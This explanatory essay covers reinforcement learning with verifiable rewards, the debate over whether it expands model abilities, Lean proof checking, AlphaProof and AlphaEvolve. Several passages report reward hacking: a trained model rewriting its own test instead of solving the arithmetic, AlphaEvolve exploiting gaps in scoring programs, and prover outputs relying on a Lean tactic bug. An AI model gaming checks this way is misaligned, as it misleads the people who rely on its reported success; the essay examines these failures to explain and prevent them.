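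GRPO also limits how much one round can change the policy. It tracks the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one. With a limit of 1.2, for example, raising an accepted answer's probability by more than 20% doesn't improve the training objective any further. The model then writes new answers for the next round. Many versions also add a KL penalty.

An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network to predict the reward, much as AlphaGo's value network predicted the winner. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes the best-known experiment with GRPO, notes that this network is usually about as large as the model itself. Predicting the reward is also difficult, because a long solution may later reverse what it says at the start. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead.

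### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released that paper as a preprint in January 2025. That September, *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version by Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) quotes a researcher who called the model "quite influential".

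DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, which has learned only to continue text. Most companies would first have fine-tuned the model on worked solutions. DeepSeek skipped this step because it suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model tried. It also argued that written solutions often leave out where a person reconsidered or checked a step. DeepSeek did not test these reasons, which would have required a second model that differed only in having learned from human solutions first.

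The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to putting the reasoning and the answer between the right markers. A program checked the final answers to mathematics problems against a stored key and checked code by running a set of tests. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it had no easy way to tell whether they were correct. It also avoided learned reward models because it had seen policies exploit them.

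In each of 10,400 training steps, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. The KL penalty was very small (β = 0.001), and every 400 steps DeepSeek replaced the reference policy with the latest version of the model. The penalty therefore slowed the model's changes but did not keep it near its starting point.

DeepSeek measured progress on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students with 30 problems, each answered by a whole number from 0 to 999. The base model answered 15.6% correctly, and the trained model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, answered 77.9% correctly. The January preprint of *DeepSeek-R1* gave the trained model's score as 71.0%. Taking the most common of several answers raised the score to 86.7%. The average human contestant scored much lower.

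Some of the improvement came from longer answers. During training, the model's reasoning grew from hundreds of tokens (words or pieces of words) to thousands, and it began to recheck its own steps. After 8,200 steps, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer to 65,536 tokens, and accuracy then jumped. The reward did not directly depend on length or double-checking, so these habits spread because answers that had them passed the check more often.

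As of late 2026, the strongest language models solve much harder mathematics than this contest, so R1-Zero is interesting mainly for how much a simple reward changed it. People wrote the problems and the answer key, and the check rewarded answers that matched the key, so R1-Zero's success does not show that it surpassed their knowledge.

R1-Zero had far more human help than AlphaGo Zero, which its name recalls and which used no human games. Its base model had learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and electronic books, including much mathematics and code. *DeepSeek-R1* credits this text with enabling the model to write plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could pick out the good ones. Some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from those too.

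This head start greatly affects how often the model has a success to learn from. If a model solves a problem in 15.6% of attempts, a group of 16 attempts contains at least one success about 93% of the time. If it succeeds once in a million attempts, only about one group in 60,000 contains a success, and the model learns nothing about how to solve that problem from the other groups.

### Why DeepSeek put human examples back

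R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. Its training had also included little writing or general conversation. DeepSeek therefore built a second model, R1, and brought human examples back in several stages.

DeepSeek first collected thousands of R1-Zero's solutions, keeping only those that were correct and readable. People rewrote some of them in a more natural, conversational style. Another language model used these as examples for rewriting more, and people checked the results. The demonstrations had a human style, but most of the mathematics in them came from R1-Zero, which had learned by passing automatic checks.

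Later, DeepSeek fine-tuned the model on about 600,000 reasoning examples, again only correct ones, and about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks. It finished with more reinforcement learning, which included learned rewards for helpful and harmless answers. The table gives some scores at different stages of training. The last column shows how often the model followed precise instructions about its answer.

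| Version | Main training added | AIME 2024 | Chinese high-school olympiad 2024 | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Checked rewards, applied directly to the base model | 77.9% | 88.1% | 46.6% |
| R1 Dev1 | Fine-tuning of the base model on edited solutions | 59.0% | 58.0% | 71.7% |
| R1 Dev2 | Checked rewards, with a bonus for keeping to one language | 74.0% | 73.9% | 72.0% |
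| R1 Dev3 | Fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 77.3% | 78.1% |
| R1 | Checked rewards and learned rewards for general tasks | 79.8% | 78.8% | 83.3% |

Training on the examples improved the model's ability to follow instructions much more than training with the answer key had. It may also have hurt performance on the Chinese olympiad, where the finished R1 scored about nine points below R1-Zero. But the two models differ in much more than their exposure to human style, so these scores cannot show how much of the gap the examples caused.

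The evidence is clearer for the language bonus, which DeepSeek tested separately. The bonus rewarded the model for the share of its words that were in the intended language, and slightly lowered its performance. DeepSeek kept the bonus because people found the results easier to read. A user who needs to follow the reasoning may well accept a few more wrong answers, and checking answers against a key can't show whether that trade-off is worthwhile.

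DeepSeek also warned that the conversational style could lead users to trust the model too much. R1 wrote "I" in its reasoning more often than R1-Zero did because of choices DeepSeek made about the examples.

### New ability or better odds

A large rise in first-attempt accuracy could mean that a model has learned to solve problems that were beyond it, or that it now solves reliably what it used to solve occasionally. The optimal policy for a pass/fail reward with a KL penalty fits the second description, because it only raises the probabilities of accepted answers that the reference policy already gives.

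Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to separate the two by giving models many attempts. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. To estimate it for one problem, they collected n answers, counted the c correct ones, and calculated the chance that a random selection of k answers would include a correct one:

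pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n. If two answers out of eight are right, pass@1 is 25%, and pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or about 79%.

Training can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@k for large k. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 5% of attempts. After training, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Its pass@1 rises from 5% to 45%, but its pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 50%.

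Yue and colleagues found this pattern in many models that other teams had trained on mathematics and programming, and in one that they had trained on geometry problems with images. To study it more closely, they trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
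|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 steps produced nearly all of the improvement on new problems and reduced the range very little. The next 300 steps raised first-attempt accuracy by 16 points on the training problems but only three on new ones, while the range on new problems fell by more than four points.

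Comparing which problems each model solved gave a similar result. On AIME 2024, a base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On 51 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained one solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed.

Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms, including GRPO, and all six trained models scored slightly higher than the base model at 256 attempts on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The differences were at most 1.2 points, but they conflict with the paper's claim that base models overtake trained ones on every benchmark. Moderate training may therefore leave the range of problems a model can solve about the same, and narrow it substantially only if training continues for longer.

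Some obvious remedies did little to recover the lost range. Making the trained model's answers more random recovered only part of it, and increasing the group size to 32 attempts helped slightly. A KL penalty with β = 0.001 barely changed first-attempt accuracy but made pass@128 much lower, even though such a penalty ought to help preserve the base model's rarer answers.

### Lucky guesses and short training runs

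With hundreds of attempts, lucky guesses become a serious problem. A model that guessed whole numbers from 0 to 999 at random would have about a 64% chance of getting an AIME problem right at least once in 1,024 tries, the number Yue and colleagues used for that contest. Programming problems are much harder to solve by luck because a program has to pass every test, so the similar results on those problems are stronger evidence.

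Yue and colleagues checked whether correct answers were lucky by reading the reasoning behind them. They chose problems that a model had solved in fewer than 5% of attempts and looked for at least one correct answer with sound reasoning. On school-level problems, they found one for 24 of 25 problems with the base model and 23 of 25 with the trained model. On AIME, they found one for five of six with the base model and four of six with the trained model. They also removed the AIME problems that a model could sometimes answer without written reasoning, and the remaining 18 showed a similar pattern.

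Even careful readers can miss a faulty step. Yue and colleagues print two of the base model's solutions as examples of correct reasoning, but one contains two arithmetic errors. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then adds 437 and 468 and gets 805 instead of 905. The errors cancel when it subtracts one total from the other, so it reaches the right answer, 73. Checking only the final answer would not catch them either.

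*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes a stricter measure called CoT-Pass@K, where CoT stands for "chain of thought", or written reasoning. A problem counts as solved only if at least one attempt has both the right answer and correct reasoning. The paper concludes that rewarding correct answers also encourages correct reasoning, even though the check covers only the answer. This would make sense if sound reasoning leads to right answers more often than unsound reasoning. The stricter measure removes lucky guesses from the comparison, but somebody has to judge the reasoning, and the example above shows that this judgement can fail too.

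Yue and colleagues' experiments were also too small to settle whether much more training would eventually take a model beyond what its base model can do. Their own training ran for 450 steps, with 128 questions per step and eight answers per question, which produced about 460,000 answers. R1-Zero's training produced more than ten times as many, and its base model has roughly 100 times as many parameters as theirs.

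Verma, who worked with only one or a few graphics processors, agrees with Yue and colleagues in a chapter called "RL Sharpens. It Does Not Expand". One of his own comparisons also gives a reason to be careful with short contests like AIME, because the ranking of the models changed when he increased the number of test examples from 36 to 500.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model* (2026) argues the opposite. A curriculum is a planned order of training problems, usually from easier to harder. In principle, it could help with problems that the base model solves once in a million attempts. Practice on easier problems might raise the odds to one in a hundred, so that groups of attempts of ordinary size would start to include successes.

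Part of the disagreement is about what it means for a base model to already have an ability. A language model gives almost every possible text at least a tiny probability, and Yue and colleagues acknowledge that random typing would eventually produce any solution. They count a solution as within reach if it turns up in 128 or 1,024 attempts. By that standard, training that raised a model's chance of solving a problem from one in a billion to one in two would have created an ability. Someone who counts any solution with a nonzero probability could accept the same measurements and say that training only improved the odds.

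Yue and colleagues suggest that games turned out differently because a language model has vastly more possible continuations than a Go player has moves, and because its attempts stay close to what it learned from text. Training can't reward a solution the model never tries. Some Qwen models improve even when their rewards are random, which is easier to explain if training mostly strengthens behavior the model already had.

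### Outdoing the demonstrations without outdoing the base model

The dispute is over how a trained model compares with its own base model, which is a separate question from whether a learner can outdo its demonstrations. In the bug example, ten programmers repaired the loop and none wrote n(n + 1)/2. The base model has probably seen the formula in textbooks, so it might propose it once in 200 attempts. If RLVR raises that rate to nine in ten, the trained model has gone beyond the ten programmers' repairs without producing anything the base model could not already produce.

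Yue and colleagues also examined a small model that had learned by imitating solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. It solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts they tested, so imitation had widened the range of problems it could solve where reinforcement learning had not. This result does not show that the model outdid R1, whose solutions were its demonstrations.

The decision to prefer a learner's answer to a teacher's depends on whether the answer is right and whether the check is good evidence of that, not on whether the base model could have found the answer with enough attempts. A company with a reliable test suite could skip the training, ask the base model for 256 repairs and keep one that passes.

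Training matters more when no check is available at the time of use. The untrained Qwen model found a right answer to 69.1% of the new problems within 256 attempts, but a student with no answer key would not know which attempt was right. Training raised the model's success rate on a single attempt from 10.2% to 28.3%. It had moved some of the check's information into the model, so the student could benefit without running the check. However, the student can rely only on the model's average success rate, because no check has confirmed the particular answer.

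### Rewarding answers that pass and look human

In the experiment by Damani and colleagues, the model that learned from tests repaired more programs than the model that imitated people, but it rewrote the code from scratch. They propose a way to get both benefits, called Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (VARL). It uses a second model, the discriminator, which learns to tell human answers from the first model's answers. The reward for an answer is

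reward = (1 if the answer passes the check, otherwise 0) × D

where D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a human wrote the answer. The two models train together, so when the first becomes better at imitating people, the discriminator has to look for subtler differences.

If people give a certain kind of answer with probability h and the model gives it with probability m, a perfect discriminator sets

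D = h / (h + m)

Suppose people make small edits 90% of the time and rewrite the program 10% of the time, while the model does the opposite. A small edit then has D = 0.9 and a rewrite has D = 0.1, so a passing small edit gets nine times the reward of a passing rewrite. As the model shifts towards small edits, both values approach 0.5 and the extra reward for small edits disappears.

On the bug-fixing task, VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, about the same as training on tests alone, and its edits were about the size of human ones. When Damani and colleagues used D as the only reward, the edits were small but the model did not repair more programs.

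If no programmer would write a formula like n(n + 1)/2, h is zero. With a perfect discriminator, multiplying by D then gives the formula no reward, even though it passes every test. Damani and colleagues say that the product makes correctness the main objective. It does ensure that a failing answer gets no reward, but a correct answer that looks entirely unlike human work gets none either.

A designer can lessen this by choosing the discriminator's input. If the input were only the size of an edit, the discriminator would treat the formula like any other short repair. In the bug-fixing experiment, the input was the whole program. For stories, Damani and colleagues used short descriptions of plot, style and tone, because a discriminator given the full text put too much weight on length and made training unstable.

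The stories had no objective check, so a language model compared each one with a human story and chose the better one. A different, stronger model judged the final results. VARL raised the writing model's win rate from 2% to 22%. Training on the first model's choices alone did slightly better, but more than half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with about 10% of human ones. Because the reward reflected only one model's preferences, these win rates are weak evidence of whether the stories were good.

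The third experiment used a check that the model could change. The model had to combine three or four numbers to reach a target and return two files, one with its solution and one with the test for it. The reward came from running the solution against the returned test, so a model could pass by rewriting the test. Another language model, o4-mini, produced the demonstrations, and in 10% of them it cheated by rewriting the test.

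The model trained with ordinary RLVR soon learned to rewrite the test and largely stopped doing the arithmetic. When a KL penalty was added for departing from the imitating model, it still cheated more than 96% of the time at every penalty strength Damani and colleagues tried. They suggest that a cheating answer can share most of its words with an honest one, so the penalty, which is applied word by word, is nearly the same for both. With VARL, accuracy on the original tests rose from 20% to 60%, and the model cheated 1% of the time.

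Cheating increased briefly under VARL, around the 30th training step, and then fell, as the formula for D would lead us to expect. If 10% of demonstrations cheat and 90% of the model's passing answers do, a cheating answer has D = 0.1 and an honest one has D = 0.9. But a model that matched the demonstrations exactly would still cheat 10% of the time, so the formula does not explain why the final rate was as low as 1%. Damani and colleagues do not claim that VARL will always prevent cheating. It depends on mostly honest demonstrations and a discriminator that can distinguish honest answers from cheating ones.

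### Learning from experts without a check

Cai and Provilkov's *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) addresses tasks that have expert answers but no automatic check. Its method, RARO, also sets a model against a critic, but uses the critic's verdict in place of the check. One model plays both roles and reasons before it responds. Damani and colleagues report that RARO performs strongly without a task-specific checker, but that their own discriminator failed to improve bug fixing when it was the only source of reward.

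RARO can be used for far more tasks than VARL, but its reward gives a learner much weaker grounds for departing from the experts' demonstrations. VARL's tests can show that a repair is wrong even if it looks perfectly human. RARO's critic learns what a good answer is from the experts, so it has no independent way to detect a mistake that they all make. If all ten programmers had moved the start of the loop from 1 to 0, a critic trained on their repairs would have favoured that change, even though running the program once on n = 4 would have shown it to be useless.

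## Published results that anyone can check: proofs, algorithms and constructions

The language-model experiments measured how often a model is right across hundreds of questions. A published proof or algorithm is a single answer, which readers can often check without access to the model that produced it. They can then accept the answer even if they have no reason to trust the model, as long as they know what the check covers.

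### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics precisely enough that a computer can check it. This is a complete theorem with its proof:

```
theorem add_nothing (n : Nat) : n + 0 = n := by
  rfl
```

The first line states that n + 0 = n for every natural number n, which in Lean means 0, 1, 2 and so on. The second line is the proof. The command `rfl`, short for reflexivity, succeeds when two expressions become identical after Lean applies their definitions. Lean defines addition by two rules:

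n + 0 = n

n + (m + 1) = (n + m) + 1

The first rule turns the left side of the statement into n, so the two sides match.

The same command fails on 0 + n = n, which is also true. The first rule applies when the second number is 0, and the second rule applies when it has the form m + 1. Since n could be either, the proof has to treat the two cases separately. For 0, the first rule gives 0 + 0 = 0. For m + 1, the second rule gives (0 + m) + 1, which equals m + 1 if the statement holds for m. The statement therefore holds for 0, then 1, then 2, and so on for every natural number. Mathematicians call this argument induction.

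In Lean, commands like `rfl` are called tactics. Some tactics run long searches, and any tactic could contain a bug, so each one has to produce a detailed proof. A much smaller program, the kernel, checks every step of that proof against the rules of the logic. Because the kernel is small, a sceptic can write another one and use it to check the same proof.

In the bug example, someone could prove in Lean that the numbers from 1 to n add up to n(n + 1)/2 for every natural number n. The kernel would correctly accept the proof, but the proof would not cover −3, which is not a natural number, so the company could still install a faulty repair.

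### When the formal statement is wrong

A person or program has to translate each problem into Lean before anyone can prove it, and the kernel can't detect a mistranslation. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, looked for such mistakes in five collections of formal problems that researchers use to test AI provers. They ran automatic checkers over 13 published versions of these collections, 10,318 problems in all, and got 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases, the checkers certified the fault, for example by finding numbers for which the supposed theorem is false.

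The individual faults are more informative than these totals, which do not give an error rate because many problems appear in several versions and many warnings are harmless. About half of the certified faults also seem to come from the ProverBench collection's practice of including axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof.

| Fault | Example | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero | In Lean, 2 − 3 = 0 | The statement means something different from the same formula on paper |
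| Division by zero has a value | In Lean, 2/0 = 0 | The statement covers cases that should be undefined |
| Wrong range of numbers | "Positive integers" becomes "natural numbers" | The statement must also hold for 0 |
| Missing part | The problem also asks when two sides are equal, but the translation leaves this out | The statement is easier to prove |
| Contradictory assumptions | The translation assumes something that is never true | Any conclusion follows |

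Sometimes the original problem is wrong. One ProverBench problem concerns whole-number solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy. It sets u = y − 2x and gives the general solution as x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ. For n = 1, the formula gives x = 2 and u = 1, so y = 5. The left side is then 28 and the right side is 40. Swapping x and u in the formula gives x = 1 and y = 4, for which both sides equal 16.

Faults in problem statements can lower or raise a prover's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues took 20 problems that two provers could not have solved because of certified faults, and corrected the statements by hand. One prover then solved three of the problems, and the other solved two. In another collection, some statements were weaker than the problems they came from, and repairing them lowered the provers' scores.

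A weakened statement can also make a system appear to have solved an open problem. People have been translating into Lean the many problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős left. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe how Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, found a valid but trivial proof of the formal version of Erdős Problem 124. Nobody had noticed until then that the formal version was weaker than the problem Erdős intended.

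An unexpectedly easy proof is a useful warning that a formal statement may not match the original theorem. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) instructs an AI auditor to look for errors in the translated theorems, and adds that finding a simple proof or disproof "would be a wonderful outcome" because it would reveal a mistranslation. This check works best when the mistranslation has made the statement trivial or false. It could miss a wrong translation that is just as hard to prove or disprove as the original.

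Language models can help compare a translation with the original, but their warnings need checking. On 92 problems that Ammanamanchi and colleagues had labelled for faults, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the faults, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. Gupta and Joshi cite a system that translates answers into a formal language and then tries to prove them. Of the answers it accepts, 84.5% are right. The other 15.5% are wrong despite having a valid proof, so many of these errors probably come from translation.

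A prover can also exploit weaknesses outside the kernel. The tactic `apply?` searches for a result that would help with the current step. In older versions of Lean, a bug could make it report success although the kernel had not checked the finished theorem. At least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug, which Lean's developers have since fixed. Another tactic, `native_decide`, relies on Lean's compiler as well as the kernel, and compiler bugs have produced "proofs" of false statements. Anyone checking an important result should therefore rerun it in a current version of Lean and list the axioms it uses. They also need to read the statement and every definition it depends on, which is usually much quicker than reading the proof.

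### AlphaProof

People have written far less mathematics in Lean than in ordinary language, so a model that only imitated formal proofs would have few examples. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof generates its own examples. According to *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (Google DeepMind, 2024), a version of the language model Gemini first translated about a million problems into Lean. Nature Asia's 2025 announcement of the *Nature* paper on AlphaProof gives the number of formal statements as 80 million. If both figures describe the same data, the translator wrote about 80 versions of each problem.

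AlphaProof uses the training method of AlphaZero, the program that learned chess and Go by self-play. A language model suggests proof steps, and a search combines them into attempts to prove or disprove each statement. Lean checks these attempts, and every proof that passes becomes training material for the language model, which can then guide the search through harder problems.

The check is stronger here than in Go, because a valid proof stays valid, whereas a winning Go program can still lose to a new opponent, as KataGo did to one that captured its rings of stones.

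Mistranslating a problem into formal language also does less damage in training than in use. The mistranslated problem is still a precise statement, so AlphaProof can practise on it and learn valid reasoning. In a contest, it would be answering the wrong question. People translated the problems by hand for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. A separate program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth. Two mathematicians marked the solutions and gave them 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. The systems took up to three days on some problems, while students had two sessions of four and a half hours. AlphaProof kept training during the contest on variations of the problems it was trying to solve. On the day of the announcement, a discussion in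 the Lean community (2024) linked to the Lean proofs, so outsiders could examine them.

The people who set the International Mathematical Olympiad problems already knew how to solve them, so AlphaProof's result did not correct or extend their knowledge. But its proofs did not have to resemble their solutions, and the markers did not have to trust the system. A later Google system reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 contest.

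### Searching for programs

Solving some open problems means finding an object instead of a proof. For example, the goal may be to connect 50 points with as many lines as possible without forming a triangle or a closed loop of four lines. Anyone can check a proposed network by counting the lines and looking for triangles and four-line loops. The best network joins each point to seven others, which makes 50 × 7/2 = 175 lines.

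*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) uses this problem to explain AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for such objects. A simple search would start with a random network, add or remove a line, and keep the change if the score improves. AlphaEvolve instead changes a program that produces the network. It keeps a collection of programs, and in each round a language model receives some of the better ones and writes altered versions. A scoring program, usually supplied by the user, runs the new programs and scores them. The best become starting points for the next round.

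A call to a language model takes much longer than adding a line to a network. But many of the best mathematical objects have a regular structure that a short program can describe, and a small change to the program can alter the whole object. AlphaEvolve can also write search programs. Each runs for a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and tries to improve on the best object so far, so one slow call to the language model can lead to millions of quick trials.

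AlphaEvolve's method comes from an earlier system, FunSearch. FunSearch changed a single function of 10 to 20 lines and needed millions of samples from a language model, whereas AlphaEvolve can change files of several hundred lines and typically needs thousands of samples. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) lists FunSearch's record-breaking cap sets among the first results that language models produced on open problems.

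A cap set is a set of points whose coordinates are all 0, 1 or 2, with no three points on a line. Lines wrap around the edges of the grid, so three different points are on a line if each coordinate adds up to a multiple of three. In two dimensions, (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set. Checking this means finding the third point on the line through each of the six pairs. The line through (0,0) and (0,1), for example, also contains (0,2), which is not in the set, and the third point for each of the other five pairs is also outside it. A computer can do the same for a large set in many dimensions.

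Such a construction shows that an object of that size exists, but ruling out every larger one takes a proof. Georgiev and colleagues note that AlphaEvolve is suited to finding such constructions.

### A record to check by hand

Multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers, is one of the most common jobs in computing. If the first matrix has rows (a, b) and (c, d) and the second has rows (e, f) and (g, h), their product has rows (ae + bg, af + bh) and (ce + dg, cf + dh). Computing these entries directly takes eight multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a method that takes seven. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2025) writes out his method. The table uses it to multiply the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by the matrix with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8).

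| Product | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| p₁ = a(f − h) | 1 × −2 = −2 |
| p₂ = (a + b)h | 3 × 8 = 24 |
| p₃ = (c + d)e | 7 × 5 = 35 |
| p₄ = (b − d)(g + h) | −2 × 15 = −30 |
| p₅ = (a + d)(e + h) | 5 × 13 = 65 |
| p₆ = d(g − e) | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| p₇ = (c − a)(e + f) | 2 × 11 = 22 |

Additions and subtractions then give the four entries:

top left = p₅ + p₄ − p₂ + p₆ = 19

top right = p₁ + p₂ = 22

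bottom left = p₃ + p₆ = 43

bottom right = p₅ + p₇ + p₁ − p₃ = 50

The obvious method gives the same numbers for this example, and a little algebra shows that the two methods agree in every case. The top right entry is p₁ + p₂ = (af − ah) + (ah + bh) = af + bh, which matches the obvious method. The other three entries work out in the same way.

The algebra never swaps the order of a multiplication, so the letters can stand for matrices as well as numbers. A four-by-four matrix is a two-by-two arrangement of smaller matrices, so two of them can be multiplied by applying Strassen's method twice, which takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a scheme that takes 48. A computer can check the scheme by expanding the products and comparing 4,096 coefficients with their correct values, which are 64 ones and 4,032 zeros. The check doesn't depend on how AlphaEvolve found the scheme or how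 often AlphaEvolve fails.

Before AlphaEvolve's record, another team had announced a similar result, and a scheme with 47 multiplications existed for arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0. AlphaEvolve's scheme also used complex numbers, which involve the square root of −1 and make each multiplication take more computation if the matrices contain only ordinary numbers.

Dumas and colleagues removed the complex numbers. If U, V and W are fixed matrices that have inverses, then

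(U⁻¹AV)(V⁻¹BW) = U⁻¹(AB)W

because V and V⁻¹ cancel. One can therefore transform A and B, apply the 48-multiplication scheme, and undo the transformation. This produces a new scheme with the same number of multiplications, because the count leaves out multiplication by fixed numbers. They found a choice of U, V and W that leaves only fractions, so the scheme works in any arithmetic that allows division by two.

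The same three mathematicians reduced the rounding errors in *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026). By one measure, the error bound now grows as the matrix size to the power 2.335, compared with 2.628 for their earlier version, but the leading term of the operation count is about a fifth larger. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) then reduced the remaining work to 204 additions, subtractions and multiplications by fixed numbers.

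Even this version is a poor choice for a single pair of four-by-four matrices of ordinary numbers, because it takes 252 operations and the obvious method takes 112 (64 multiplications and 48 additions). The saving in multiplications matters for large matrices, where each of the scheme's 48 multiplications is itself a long calculation. Five levels of the scheme multiply two 1024-by-1024 matrices with about 10% fewer multiplications than Strassen's method.

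Counting multiplications proved that AlphaEvolve's method uses fewer than 49, but a programmer choosing a method also needs to know its rounding errors and number of additions. People reduced both after the count had established the record.

### Scoring programs with gaps

Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from several areas of mathematics. It matched the best known result on most of them, improved several and fell short on others. In one case, the cheapest language model they tried beat a published bound over many runs that cost a few dollars in total. A weak model can succeed this way because the scoring program discards its failures.

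The same reliance on the score can produce false successes. Georgiev and colleagues saw what they call a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve exploited gaps in the scoring program instead of solving the problem. Some gaps arose because a condition had to hold everywhere but the program tested it only at selected points. Suppose a function must never be negative, but the program tests it only at whole numbers. The function (x − 1)(x − 2) passes because it is zero at 1 and 2 and positive at every other whole number, even though it is −0.25 at x = 1.5.

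They recommend designing scoring programs carefully, because the score must also guide the search. In one problem, the goal was to find cylinders that all touch each other. Scoring the distances between the cylinders worked better than counting the touching pairs, which would not show whether a near miss was improving.

Outsiders can check the final object without relying on the scoring program at all, if they know the exact conditions. In one problem, AlphaEvolve looked for small Kakeya sets. These live in a grid whose coordinates run from 0 to p − 1, where p is a prime and arithmetic wraps around at p, and they must contain a complete line in every direction. For primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, AlphaEvolve found a three-dimensional set with

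p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points. For p = 5, that is 53 of the 125 points in the grid.

Georgiev and colleagues gave the construction to another Google system, Deep Think, which derived the formula and a proof in ordinary language. They compared the formula with the actual sizes for several primes. Because this could not establish the formula for all primes, the proof also mattered, and AlphaProof turned it into a machine-checked proof in Lean. The same systems also produced a result in four dimensions, but AlphaProof could not handle that proof and there was no exact formula to compare with the sizes, so Georgiev and colleagues had to check the argument by hand.

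Human knowledge also shaped the results. In a related problem, AlphaEvolve at first found only sets clearly worse than the best known one. After the researchers told it what size was possible, but not how to reach it, it soon came close and eventually matched that size to the precision they were measuring. They report that AlphaEvolve always did much better when an expert on the problem used it, and that it is probably the wrong tool when progress needs a genuinely new idea.

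They also say that preparing a problem took up to a few hours on average. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts use AlphaEvolve, describes many months of effort to find the hidden constraints and scores that led to valid solutions. The problems may have differed, but writing a first scoring program is also much quicker than discovering everything it leaves out.

### From Erdős problems to Navier–Stokes

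A correct proof may still not be new. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the solutions were already in the literature. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about the problems, explained that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found papers he had missed. That would have been enough for someone who only wanted the answers, but a proof checker could not have caught the false claim of discovery.

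A much larger claim followed in September 2026, when OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The problem is whether solutions to the equations that describe flowing fluids can break down. It is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes of a million dollars each in 2000.

NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believed the 166-page proof was technically correct but found it very hard to learn from. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the mathematicians who tested AlphaEvolve, said that the paper "is not written for humans" and needed serious rewriting before it could help the field. Other mathematicians had been close to a solution. Twenty-five Fields Medal winners signed a statement criticising "misaligned goals" between AI companies and mathematicians.

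The value of the proof therefore depends on what people wanted from it. A correct proof shows whether the equations can break down, even if it is unpleasant to read. But researchers had hoped that solving the problem would give them new tools for understanding fluids, and a proof can be correct without providing any.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of results. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that many came with Lean proofs and that OpenAI planned to add more. Outsiders need much less work to check a manuscript that has a Lean proof than one that doesn't.

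| | With a Lean proof | Without a Lean proof |
|---|---|---|
| What a computer can check | Every step of the proof, from the definitions and axioms to the formal statement | Individual calculations, where someone sets them up |
| What a person must check | That the formal statement and its definitions match the claim | The whole argument |
| Whether the result is new and important | A person must judge | A person must judge |

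The claims include a solution of the Kakeya conjecture in four dimensions. The conjecture is that any set in four-dimensional space that contains a line segment in every direction must have dimension four, in a technical sense that also applies to very irregular sets. This problem concerns ordinary continuous space, unlike AlphaEvolve's search on a finite grid. Lean's kernel could check the argument in a Lean proof, but a reader would still have to confirm that the proof defines this dimension correctly.

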